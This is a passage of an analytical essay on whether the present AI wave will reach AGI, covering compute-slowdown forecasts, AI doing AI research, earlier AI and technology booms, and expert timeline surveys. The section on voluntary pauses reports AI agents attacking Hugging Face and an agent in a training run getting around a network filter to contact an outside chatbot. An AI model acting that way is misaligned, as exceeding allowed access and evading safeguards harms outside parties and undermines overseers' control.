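Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay grows to seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability, because harder targets require more progress after the slowdown begins.

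Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their training methods. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within each family and test, or 95% after a correction for how well each language model's size matched its data. But the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest language models, and the researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

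The forecast depends on compute and time horizon both having grown roughly exponentially from 2019 to 2025. The number of researchers also grew quickly over those years and would fit the trend in time horizon about as well as compute does. In 2024, when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards came into use, time horizons started doubling about every four months instead of seven, though OpenAI's compute grew at much the same pace in 2024 and 2025. A new method evidently changed the relationship between compute and time horizon, as someone who believes in tinkering would expect, and another could change it again.

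The faster pace also makes the slowdown matter less for some targets. 80,000 Hours reports that the best models of September 2026 could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, which is nearly six doublings longer. At four months per doubling, models would reach month-long tasks in the second half of 2028, before most of the limits on compute take hold. The limits may therefore come too late to matter if AGI only requires one-month tasks, but a system that has to do ten-year projects would face all of them.

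### What it does to tinkering

A company that gets less new compute than it expected also runs fewer or smaller experiments, and this affects how often it makes discoveries. Among many independent tests of a given size, each is equally likely to be the best so far. If the number run each year quadruples annually, the latest year always contains three-quarters of all tests ever run, so the chance that it produced a new record is 75%. If growth slows to 1.56-fold a year after a long period of quadrupling, that chance falls to 54% in the first slow year and eventually to 36%.

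A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* estimated a similar lag. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of improvement in methods would take two or three years to halve, partly because people would learn to use what they had more carefully. If growth in compute drops sharply by 2029, an obvious slowdown in AI might not appear until 2031 or 2032. The model from Whitfill's group adjusts within months, which seems too fast for organisations that plan a training run a year ahead.

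If a company's compute for experiments and its largest training runs both grow more slowly, it can still run the same number of tests each year at a fixed fraction of full scale, such as 1%. Researchers would also spend longer at each scale, so they could finish trying the combinations it made possible.

But that would create the conditions in which Nesov expects tinkering to fail. Scaling would supply new parts more slowly, and researchers could run out of simple experiments in the meantime.

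80,000 Hours estimates that progress which used to take two years would take three to five if compute growth slowed, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce slowed too. Simple arithmetic gives similar numbers. Suppose compute quadruples each year and better methods triple what a given amount of compute can do, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. If compute growth falls to 1.56-fold and methods keep improving as before, two years of progress takes 3.2 years. If improvement in methods slows in the same proportion as compute growth, it takes 6.2 years. Most of the uncertainty about the 2030s is therefore about whether methods can keep improving at the same rate when compute grows more slowly.

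### People

The number of human researchers can't keep multiplying forever either. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate, it would have almost a million after ten more years. The number of papers on machine learning has doubled about every two years.

80,000 Hours thinks the workforce can easily keep growing to the end of the decade, but that its growth will probably slow in the early 2030s, at about the time chips become scarce. It concludes that by about 2030, AI will either be good enough to sustain its own progress or start to progress more slowly. This is a good argument that the next few years matter more than the ones after them, but not that progress will stop if they pass without AGI. Epoch AI expects no "wall" in 2029 even if the leading developers can no longer grow, because they can keep adding chips at a constant level of spending,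 the chips will keep getting better, and researchers can do a lot with a fixed amount of compute.

Benson-Tilsen would add that the number of employees is the wrong measure. He thinks original thought about intelligence has grown only a little during the boom, so if the boom ended, the field would lose proportionally less of that thought than of its staff.

### AI as a researcher

If AI could do the research, the shortage of people would hardly matter. The companies say they are getting closer to this. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was partly rating its own work. The company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, though METR estimated in November that the pace had about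 doubled.

The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

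Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two research papers that had not yet been published, so the answers couldn't be in the training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, and both companies have released stronger models since. Still, the agents failed at the research even though they succeeded at the programming, which is mostly what the companies' figures measure.

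Anthropic's staff also estimate how much AI speeds up their coding, and 80,000 Hours reports that their estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times within seven months. If coding is half of a researcher's work, a fourfold speed-up in coding makes the whole job only 1.6 times as fast. The AI Futures Project estimates that programmers at AI companies are about twice as productive with AI as without it, and that extending the trend gives a factor of 20 in 2028. In its model, a factor of 20 would be enough to visibly speed up AI progress as a whole. Seven months of people's impressions is weak evidence for extending the trend that far.

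A speed-up is also not the same as a process that keeps itself going. An appendix to the paper by Whitfill and colleagues adds research labour to their model, with α for how much the research depends on labour as opposed to experiments. Now suppose that AI does all the labour, that better methods increase the amount of it in proportion, and that the company gets no new chips. If A stands for the quality of the methods, then

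growth rate of A is proportional to A^(αλ − β)

When αλ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next, so progress accelerates even without more chips. When αλ is smaller than β, progress slows. For example, with α = 0.5 and λ = 1, every doubling in the quality of methods raises the growth rate by 15% if β is 0.3 and lowers it by 29% if β is 1. The paper's main forecast assumes that only experiments matter, which means α is zero and AI labour makes no difference.

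Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to say which case the world is in. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic doesn't settle it, because the company was adding compute at the same time, and even fading feedback gives a large boost while compute is growing. A slowdown in compute growth would be a better test. Methods will keep improving at much the same rate if AI labour can replace experiments, and will otherwise improve more slowly as compute growth slows.

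Ord has a different doubt about AI research by AI. People who expect it to take off tend to imagine research as hill-climbing, in which you make a small change, measure the result and keep whatever works. AI can already do much of this. But researchers also decide which problems are worth working on, notice when an idea is confused and occasionally invent a new way of looking at intelligence. Ord's examples are connectionism, the idea that networks of simple units can think, and the idea that intelligence is a kind of compression. He hasn't seen current systems come up with anything like these.

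This is a serious objection to the claim that AI will reach AGI by improving itself, and Benson-Tilsen makes much the same one. It is weaker against Nesov's forecast, because tinkering is mostly hill-climbing with an occasional odd combination, which cheap AI labour is well suited to do. Agents that can't think of a new theory could still try thousands of variations on a training recipe for as long as they have the chips to run them, and advances of an unspecified kind could continue well after human researchers had lost interest in looking for them.

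### Pauses by choice

In 2026 some of the leading companies deliberately paused parts of their training. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training that involved tools for its most capable models. It set no end date, and the Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause didn't stop research, since OpenAI's researchers still used coding agents heavily in October.

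Such pauses slow AI down, but they aren't evidence about whether the ideas have run out. Anyone watching for Nesov's third sign, a year or two without a significant breakthrough, will therefore have to subtract any time after 2026 when the companies weren't looking. In the earlier example, two empty years lowered the probability of a live pool of parts from 80% to about 40%. If researchers had been idle for six of those months, only eighteen months would count as searching, and the probability would be 51%.

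## Earlier waves in AI and other technologies

Nobody knows yet how the present wave will end, but several earlier ones are over. In each, researchers got new parts, made fast progress for some years and told the public what they would build. We can check whether they built it before progress slowed, and what happened to the parts.

### The perceptron

A perceptron is an early kind of neural network. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used a rule for learning the weights that shifts them a little after each wrong answer. He showed that if some setting of the weights sorts the examples correctly, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

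The US Navy funded Rosenblatt's perceptron and presented it to the press in July 1958. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes the coverage. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt said later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He thought instant speech translation would take only one more step, though a difficult one.

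The demonstration was much more modest. A perceptron simulated on a $2 million computer learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and got 97 out of 100 right. Its measure of similarity was how much two images overlapped, so it couldn't have distinguished squares from triangles of about the same size in random positions.

Perhaps as many as a hundred groups experimented with the idea. Marvin Minsky, Rosenblatt's main critic, recalled that people were getting worried by 1965 because they wanted money for bigger machines, but the existing ones "didn't seem to be going anywhere".

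A bigger machine of the same kind wouldn't have helped with some problems. Take a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, it needs

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ and 0 ≤ θ

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, w₁ + w₂ must also be greater than θ. This contradicts the third condition, so no weights work. A network with another layer can solve the problem, but nobody had an effective way to train one. Rosenblatt included this in a list of fifteen open problems in 1962.

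In Olazaran's account, the crisis was already well under way by 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, the book often blamed for the collapse. The book proved limits on what such machines can do, and Olazaran treats it as the final push. Papert (1988) complained that readers had taken it as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown much less.

The missing part was backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. It became widely known in 1986, and developers now use it to train every large language model. This case fits Benson-Tilsen's view quite well, because about seven years of enthusiastic tinkering ended for lack of one idea, on roughly the scale he has in mind, and the idea took about twenty more years to become widely known. But backpropagation is mostly the chain rule from calculus, so the missing idea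 wasn't very deep.

Work on other approaches to AI continued in the meantime. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he denied having said it. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI research grew steadily in the 1970s, although many accounts describe those years as the first "AI winter", a period of disappointment and lost funding. According to Haigh, membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or about 23% a year. Membership doesn't measure progress, but the rise shows that a field can grow while one approach within it fails.

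### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Programmers got the rules by interviewing specialists. In 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation began using an expert system called XCON to work out which components a customer's computer needed, and reported savings of tens of millions of dollars a year.

Governments then set much larger goals. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. The US Defense Department responded in 1983 with a programme whose aims included self-driving vehicles.

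According to *A History of AI*, a 1984 conference session called "The Dark Ages of AI" opened with a warning of "deep unease" among experienced researchers that high expectations would end in disaster. Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that in five years the big strategic bets had gone nowhere and the startups had failed. This was close to what happened. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, the American programme stopped new AI spending in 1988, and the Japanese project ended without reaching its original goals.

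The rules were expensive to collect, and the programs could fail badly on cases the rules didn't cover. Each new rule also created more work because it could conflict with any of the old ones. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that could conflict, while one with 6,000 has about 18 million. In the models of search, more parts mean more chances of a discovery, but in these programs more rules also meant more ways to fail.

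Expert systems remained useful in narrow jobs, such as checking forms and applying business rules, but they never became the basis of a general AI. *AI memories*, by someone who worked with AI vendors at the time, says the business "never grew to be very large" and got undue attention. Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM is harsher, describing a government-funded bubble followed by a two-decade slump.

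Progress continued under other names despite the slump. A later column in Communications of the ACM explains that AI researchers moved towards methods based on probability, and that people usually called the revived neural networks "machine learning". Still, a bust can do lasting damage to a field. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the expert-systems and language-model booms and points out that busts reduce research funding as well as commercial investment. A wave can therefore end before researchers have tried all its promising combinations.

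### Games

In December 2013 the London company DeepMind described a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. It combined a deep neural network with Q-learning, a method from 1989 that estimates how many points each action will eventually bring. By 2015 it reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games.

Advances in game-playing AI followed for years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, and in 2017 AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five.

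DeepMind and OpenAI wanted more than game-playing programs. DeepMind's stated mission was to "solve intelligence". In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, which let a program play games and use websites through the screen, keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that a single agent could use its experience in Universe to master unfamiliar environments quickly, which it called a major step towards general intelligence. It soon dropped the project.

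OpenAI Five needed the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice at a single game, and could play only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Few problems outside games allow so much practice or have such a clear measure of success. DeepMind's programs kept getting better at games after 2019, but many researchers moved to language models because those could do far more kinds of work.

Researchers soon found uses for the parts. PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, also trained ChatGPT from human feedback three years later, and the reasoning models combined reinforcement learning with language models even more successfully. Nesov's view fits this case better than Benson-Tilsen's, because researchers in one wave had something new to try with what was left over from the last.

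### Self-driving cars

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. The best entrant got about 7 miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course in October 2005, and six finished a course with city traffic in 2007. Their builders had combined laser scanners and detailed maps with software that learned from driving data. After 2012 developers added deep networks that were much better at recognising objects.

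The promises came with dates:

- In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would have self-driving cars within five years.
- In 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021.
- The same year, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.
- In 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis within about a year.

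All of them missed their dates. The cars handled ordinary driving well long before they could deal with rare situations, which matter because human drivers set a high standard. American drivers kill about one person per 80 million miles. If a company's cars were only that safe, the chance of driving N million miles without a death would be e^(−N/80), which falls to 5% at 240 million miles. The company would therefore need to drive about that far without a death to show, with reasonable confidence, that its cars were safer than people.

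But Waymo, which began as Google's project, kept developing its cars and opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By April 2025, it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities. Brin's forecast was several years early, and Waymo's cars still operate only in chosen areas. Other companies gave up, including General Motors, which stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. An AI wave could likewise produce systems that impress people years before anyone can rely on them.

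### Counting the failures

None of these four waves reached its advertised goal during the period of fast progress. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another failure, after f failures in n cases, as

(f + 1) / (n + 2)

All four of these cases fell short, which by Laplace's rule of succession gives an 83% chance that the next one will too. This is a poor estimate, because these cases are famous partly for their disappointments. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to solving the 50-year-old problem of predicting a single protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Neural networks for translation overtook older systems within a few years of 2014. Counting these two as successes lowers the estimate to 63%, but their goals were much narrower than AGI, so they may not belong in the same count.

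Hindsight also affects where one wave ends and another begins. If deep learning since 2012 counts as a single wave, the game-playing programs were an early part of it, and it is still going. If they count as a separate wave, the three completed waves (perceptrons, expert systems and games) each lasted about six or seven years. By late 2026 the present wave had lasted about as long counting from GPT-3, and three years longer counting from the transformer.

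Spending has changed even more. In 1958 the Navy expected to build its first perceptron in about a year for $100,000, while four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. More money buys more experiments, so failures from 1965 are weak evidence of what a field can find with today's resources. Money helps less when it goes to bigger versions of a machine that lacks a necessary part. The history is a reason to distrust people who say the goal is close, but we can't derive a useful probability from it.

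### Two histories outside AI

The official speed record for aircraft rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 976 km/h in 1945 and 3,332 km/h in 1965. At the 1945–1965 growth rate, it would have reached about 133,000 km/h by 2025, more than three times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. The actual record is 3,530 km/h, set in 1976 by the SR-71, an American spy plane.

Jet engines had already overcome one limit on speed, which was that propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. The next limit was mostly economic. For a given shape and altitude, drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so flying twice as fast takes about four times as much energy per kilometre. Fast aircraft also get very hot, and their sonic booms annoy people on the ground. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few people would pay for it. Today's airliners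 cruise no faster than the Boeing 707 of 1958, although they are much safer and use far less fuel per passenger.

This ending fits Nesov's second sign, that scaling reaches the limits of what is economically feasible. Engineers knew how to go faster. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 7,274 km/h.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first processor, released in 1971, had about 190 transistors per square millimetre, while Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has about 98 million. Density therefore doubled about 19 times in 51 years, or once every 2.7 years.

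Chipmakers needed a series of techniques to keep fitting more transistors on a chip. They print circuits with light, and they moved to shorter and shorter wavelengths to print finer lines. When they couldn't get below 193 nanometres, they put water between the lens and the chip, and later printed each layer in several passes. In 2019 they began large-scale production with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. They also redesigned the transistor several times. Each change took more work, and Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

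Chips also levelled off on one measure, clock speed, while they kept improving in other ways. The clock speed of Intel's processors rose about 5,000-fold between 1971 and 2004, from 0.74 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz. In the next twenty years it rose by only about 60%, because higher speeds produced too much heat. Designers instead used the additional transistors to do more calculations at once, which later suited neural networks very well.

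### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

People often describe such histories with a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. Its formula is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here y is the level reached at time t, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which y is halfway to the ceiling, and r is the growth rate at the start. The percentage growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − y/K)

When y is at a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 90% of the initial rate. At half the ceiling, the percentage rate is down to 50% of its initial value, but the absolute gains per year are at their largest. An observer who watches the absolute gains will be most impressed when the percentage rate has already halved.

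The table compares two logistic curves with unlimited exponential growth. All three start at 1 with r = 0.5 a year.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 129 | 148 |
| 14 | 92 | 523 | 1,097 |

In year 4 the first two curves differ by less than 6%, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. No measure of AI is precise enough to detect a difference that small. For example, the top of METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is more than four times the bottom. A good fit to exponential growth is therefore compatible with a ceiling just above the present level or far above it.

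A field can also keep growing even though each of its methods levels off. Suppose a new technique appears every five years, each follows a logistic curve with r = 1, and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. The sum of the curves grows tenfold every five years. Between the midpoints of successive curves, it falls at most about 14% below a perfect exponential. On a chart, it would look like steady growth from a single cause.

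If the next technique never arrives, the total at the current technique's midpoint is only about 11% lower than it would have been, because a new technique contributes little at first. Five years later, the total is 84% lower. It is therefore hard to tell from a smooth past record that new techniques have stopped arriving.

Reports in late 2024 that AI had hit a wall were mistaken, because slower gains from one method, pretraining, did not mean the whole field had reached a limit. The chip industry's history supports the idea that another method always arrives in time, but the history of aircraft does not.

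A new technique also doesn't have to build on the one it replaces. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed the jet engine separately from the companies that were improving piston engines. Similarly, AI capabilities could keep rising smoothly until AGI even if the method that leads to it owes little to language models. In that case, AGI wouldn't have come from tinkering with today's methods.

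### Whether this wave is special

Nesov thinks the present wave differs from earlier ones because its systems are so impressive that modest further advances might be enough for AGI. Suppose progress follows a logistic curve, and all we know about its ceiling is that it is above the present level. By a rule of thumb similar to Lindy's Law, the chance that the ceiling is at least c times the present level is 1/c. The chance that it is high enough for AGI is then 80% if AGI needs a 25% gain, and 10% if AGI needs a tenfold gain. Nesov is in effect suggesting that the c needed for AGI may be close to 1.

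People in earlier waves also thought that continued work on recent methods would be enough. Rosenblatt believed that instant translation of speech was one step away, and after the first self-driving cars, the remaining work looked small. But these early demonstrations were narrow. The perceptron could tell left from right, while current models write software, prove theorems and earn large revenues from repeat customers. If AGI is defined by ordinary office work, Nesov is probably right that it is much closer now than in any earlier wave.

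Benson-Tilsen also thinks the current wave is special, partly because of the money. He wrote in 2023 that his median estimate for AGI, 2075, would have been later if an AI winter had seemed more likely, but he thought language models should already be able to earn a lot. In 2025 he still didn't expect a large winter to come about naturally. He therefore expects people to keep working on AI rather than a repeat of the 1980s, and he worries that some of them will find what is missing.

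He disputes that an impressive system must be close to AGI. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* he suggests imagining a person who could do everything a language model can. That person would handle new problems far better than the model does. If so, the model's achievements are weaker evidence of general ability than the same achievements would be in a person. The curve may therefore have a high ceiling and still not lead to AGI.

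He compares language models with search engines, which improved quickly in the 1990s. Early in the decade, a computer could find a document if the user knew roughly where it was. By the end of it, Google could search a large part of the web in under a second, ranking pages partly by whether important pages linked to them. Within a few years, computers had gone from answering almost no questions to answering millions. Search engines kept improving for another twenty years and became one of the most profitable businesses in history, but none of them became generally intelligent.

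A large jump in what computers can do, followed by decades of further advances, doesn't have to end in AGI. Search and language models have both improved over time, but predicting where each will lead requires looking at how it works.

The comparison between search engines and models is weakest in how they work. A search engine finds text that somebody has already written, while models can write new programs and have solved mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew. Benson-Tilsen can say that models still take their concepts from people, but that is a much smaller limitation than having to take the whole answer from them.

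Search also contributed to the present wave by making Google rich enough to hire many AI researchers, rather than by becoming intelligent itself. In 2017, a group of those researchers invented the transformer while working on translation.

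## What experts and forecasters expect

History doesn't give a usable probability that the current wave of AI will reach AGI, so people often ask experts instead. Nearly all expect further advances, but they disagree widely about what follows.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that many governments support, expects general-purpose AI to improve across many specialised fields by 2028–2030. It allows for anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration in overall progress. It also says that particular abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance rises steadily, which is close to Nesov's "unspecified character". In its example, models suddenly got much better at adding large numbers once people told them to work step by step. That improvement came from a new way of using the models, so it is better evidence for tinkering than for scaling.

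Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers' predictions converged on agents getting better at coding, then mathematics, and eventually AI development itself, and differed only on what happens once agents can develop AI on their own.

### Whether current methods are enough

In the best-known survey on this question, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

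AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents in all. About a fifth were students, and two-thirds worked mainly in universities. They chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. If half of all respondents answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents about 180 people.

The question also covers only scaling, so it is narrower than people often assume. Someone who expects AGI to come from new combinations of methods could answer "very unlikely" and still agree with Nesov. Benson-Tilsen would presumably give the same answer, so the survey doesn't distinguish the two views.

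The AAAI survey is also getting old. It came out in March 2025, about six months after the first reasoning models. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. Language models have since proved new theorems while relying far less on such techniques, although their training used programs that check answers.

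In a more recent survey, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews asked 103 published AI researchers directly whether AGI needs new ideas. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the first figure would be about 10 percentage points.

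Of the same 103 researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Since these groups add up to 68 people, and 54 people thought AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 19 held both views. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, so a person can believe that ideas are missing without accepting Benson-Tilsen's long timeline.

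### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which consists of experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked the panel about a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

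In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the condition. Combining the experts' two median answers gives a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 50% chance only by about 2057.

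AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences and journals since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis included 1,580 respondents, who gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people.

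| Forecasters | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2026 | A machine matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | about 2029–2031 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
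| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The first date in the table is the median answer in the Cybernews survey, and the others are medians of people's 50% dates or answers derived from them.

Individual forecasters who follow AI closely tend to give earlier dates than the large panels. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It argues mainly that models are already clever enough for most such work and are quickly overcoming their other weaknesses, such as poor planning. It cites a shortage of computing power around 2028 as one reason AGI might come later.

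The AI Futures Project expects even faster progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, it said its timelines had become slightly shorter. Its November update is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster. "After All" suggests that the project had moved its forecast to a later date after publishing *AI 2027*.

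All these dates are answers to Nesov's second question, whether AI reaches AGI, but they are little evidence of how it would do so. A researcher who answers 2042 might expect language models to reach AGI with some tinkering, or might expect something entirely different to replace them in 2035.

### What wording, selection and deference do

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to a question about either tasks or occupations. It told both groups to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* gives the wording and explains that Katja Grace, who led the survey, intended "task" to be very general, so that an occupation is just a complicated task.

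Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Instead, it was 56 years later. In the 2023 round the gap was 69 years, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The two groups of respondents should have been similar, so at least one of these dates doesn't reflect a coherent view about the future. Perhaps people asked about "every task" think of office chores, while those asked about "every occupation" think of surgeons and plumbers.

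AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combined the two versions for an earlier round. In the combined forecast, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at 1% or less. Quoting only the date for tasks makes researchers sound much more confident about early AGI than they are.

LEAP has a different problem with wording, because panellists forecast what other panellists will say. In its first surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for AI progress. It originally presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected this after readers objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. A panellist who was sure that progress would land halfway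 between two scenarios might have answered 50% for each because they expected the panel's votes to split evenly, even though they had no uncertainty about AI progress itself.

The AGI question has the same structure, so its date includes the time it takes to convince more than half the panel. This could take years, since 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey think AGI already exists and most of their colleagues disagree. In autumn 2023, 45% of the 231 experts and analysts in Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* thought it likely that there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, and 49% thought it unlikely.

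Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got answers from about 10%. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew its addresses from. These researchers see new models first but also have the most to gain from optimism. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told Fortune (2025) that companies have made big investments that "have to pay off". Academics who work on other methods have the opposite incentive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may still include too many optimists, since people who doubt a field's potential are less likely to work in it.

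The superforecasters have fewer such interests, but most earned the title by predicting geopolitical events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Although that is serious effort for a survey, it is not much time to form an independent view on when AGI will arrive.

Many respondents probably start from a number they have heard from someone else, which is one reason Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to publish his own. If ρ is the correlation between any two respondents' errors, the average of n answers is about as accurate as the average of

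n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 1,580 respondents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten people. Adding another thousand respondents would hardly help. We can't measure ρ until AGI arrives, but experts who read the same papers and the same predictions surely have correlated errors.

### Strong progress without AGI

LEAP's experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society will be at least as large as that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity, but their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. These forecasts are close to Benson-Tilsen's position that AI can change a great deal without becoming generally intelligent.

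Part of the explanation is the word "every" in the institute's definition. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and the dates when AI reaches the required standard in each follow a bell curve with an average of 2035 and a standard deviation of six years. The latest of 100 dates drawn from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations after the average, so the last occupation would follow in about 2050. A panellist who believed this could expect AI to transform half of all office work by 2035 and still answer 2050.

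A deeper reason came up in a 2025 discussion at Epoch AI between Erdil and Barnett, whose dates for rapid economic growth differ by about twenty years. Erdil was impressed by how fast models had improved at mathematics, but he thought other skills were worth much more to the economy. To do most jobs, a worker has to carry out a plan, notice when it isn't working and change it. People don't find this impressive because almost everyone can do it.

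Erdil also expects these ordinary skills to be harder for machines, for an evolutionary reason. Computers needed a combined improvement in computing power and software of about 100,000 times to get from an average club player's level at chess to a world champion's. Human brains don't differ nearly that much. He concludes that evolution never optimised people for chess, which left a lot of room for machines to overtake them. Evolution has probably pushed people close to what is possible in skills where they are all about equally good, such as handling objects. Barnett suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a test.

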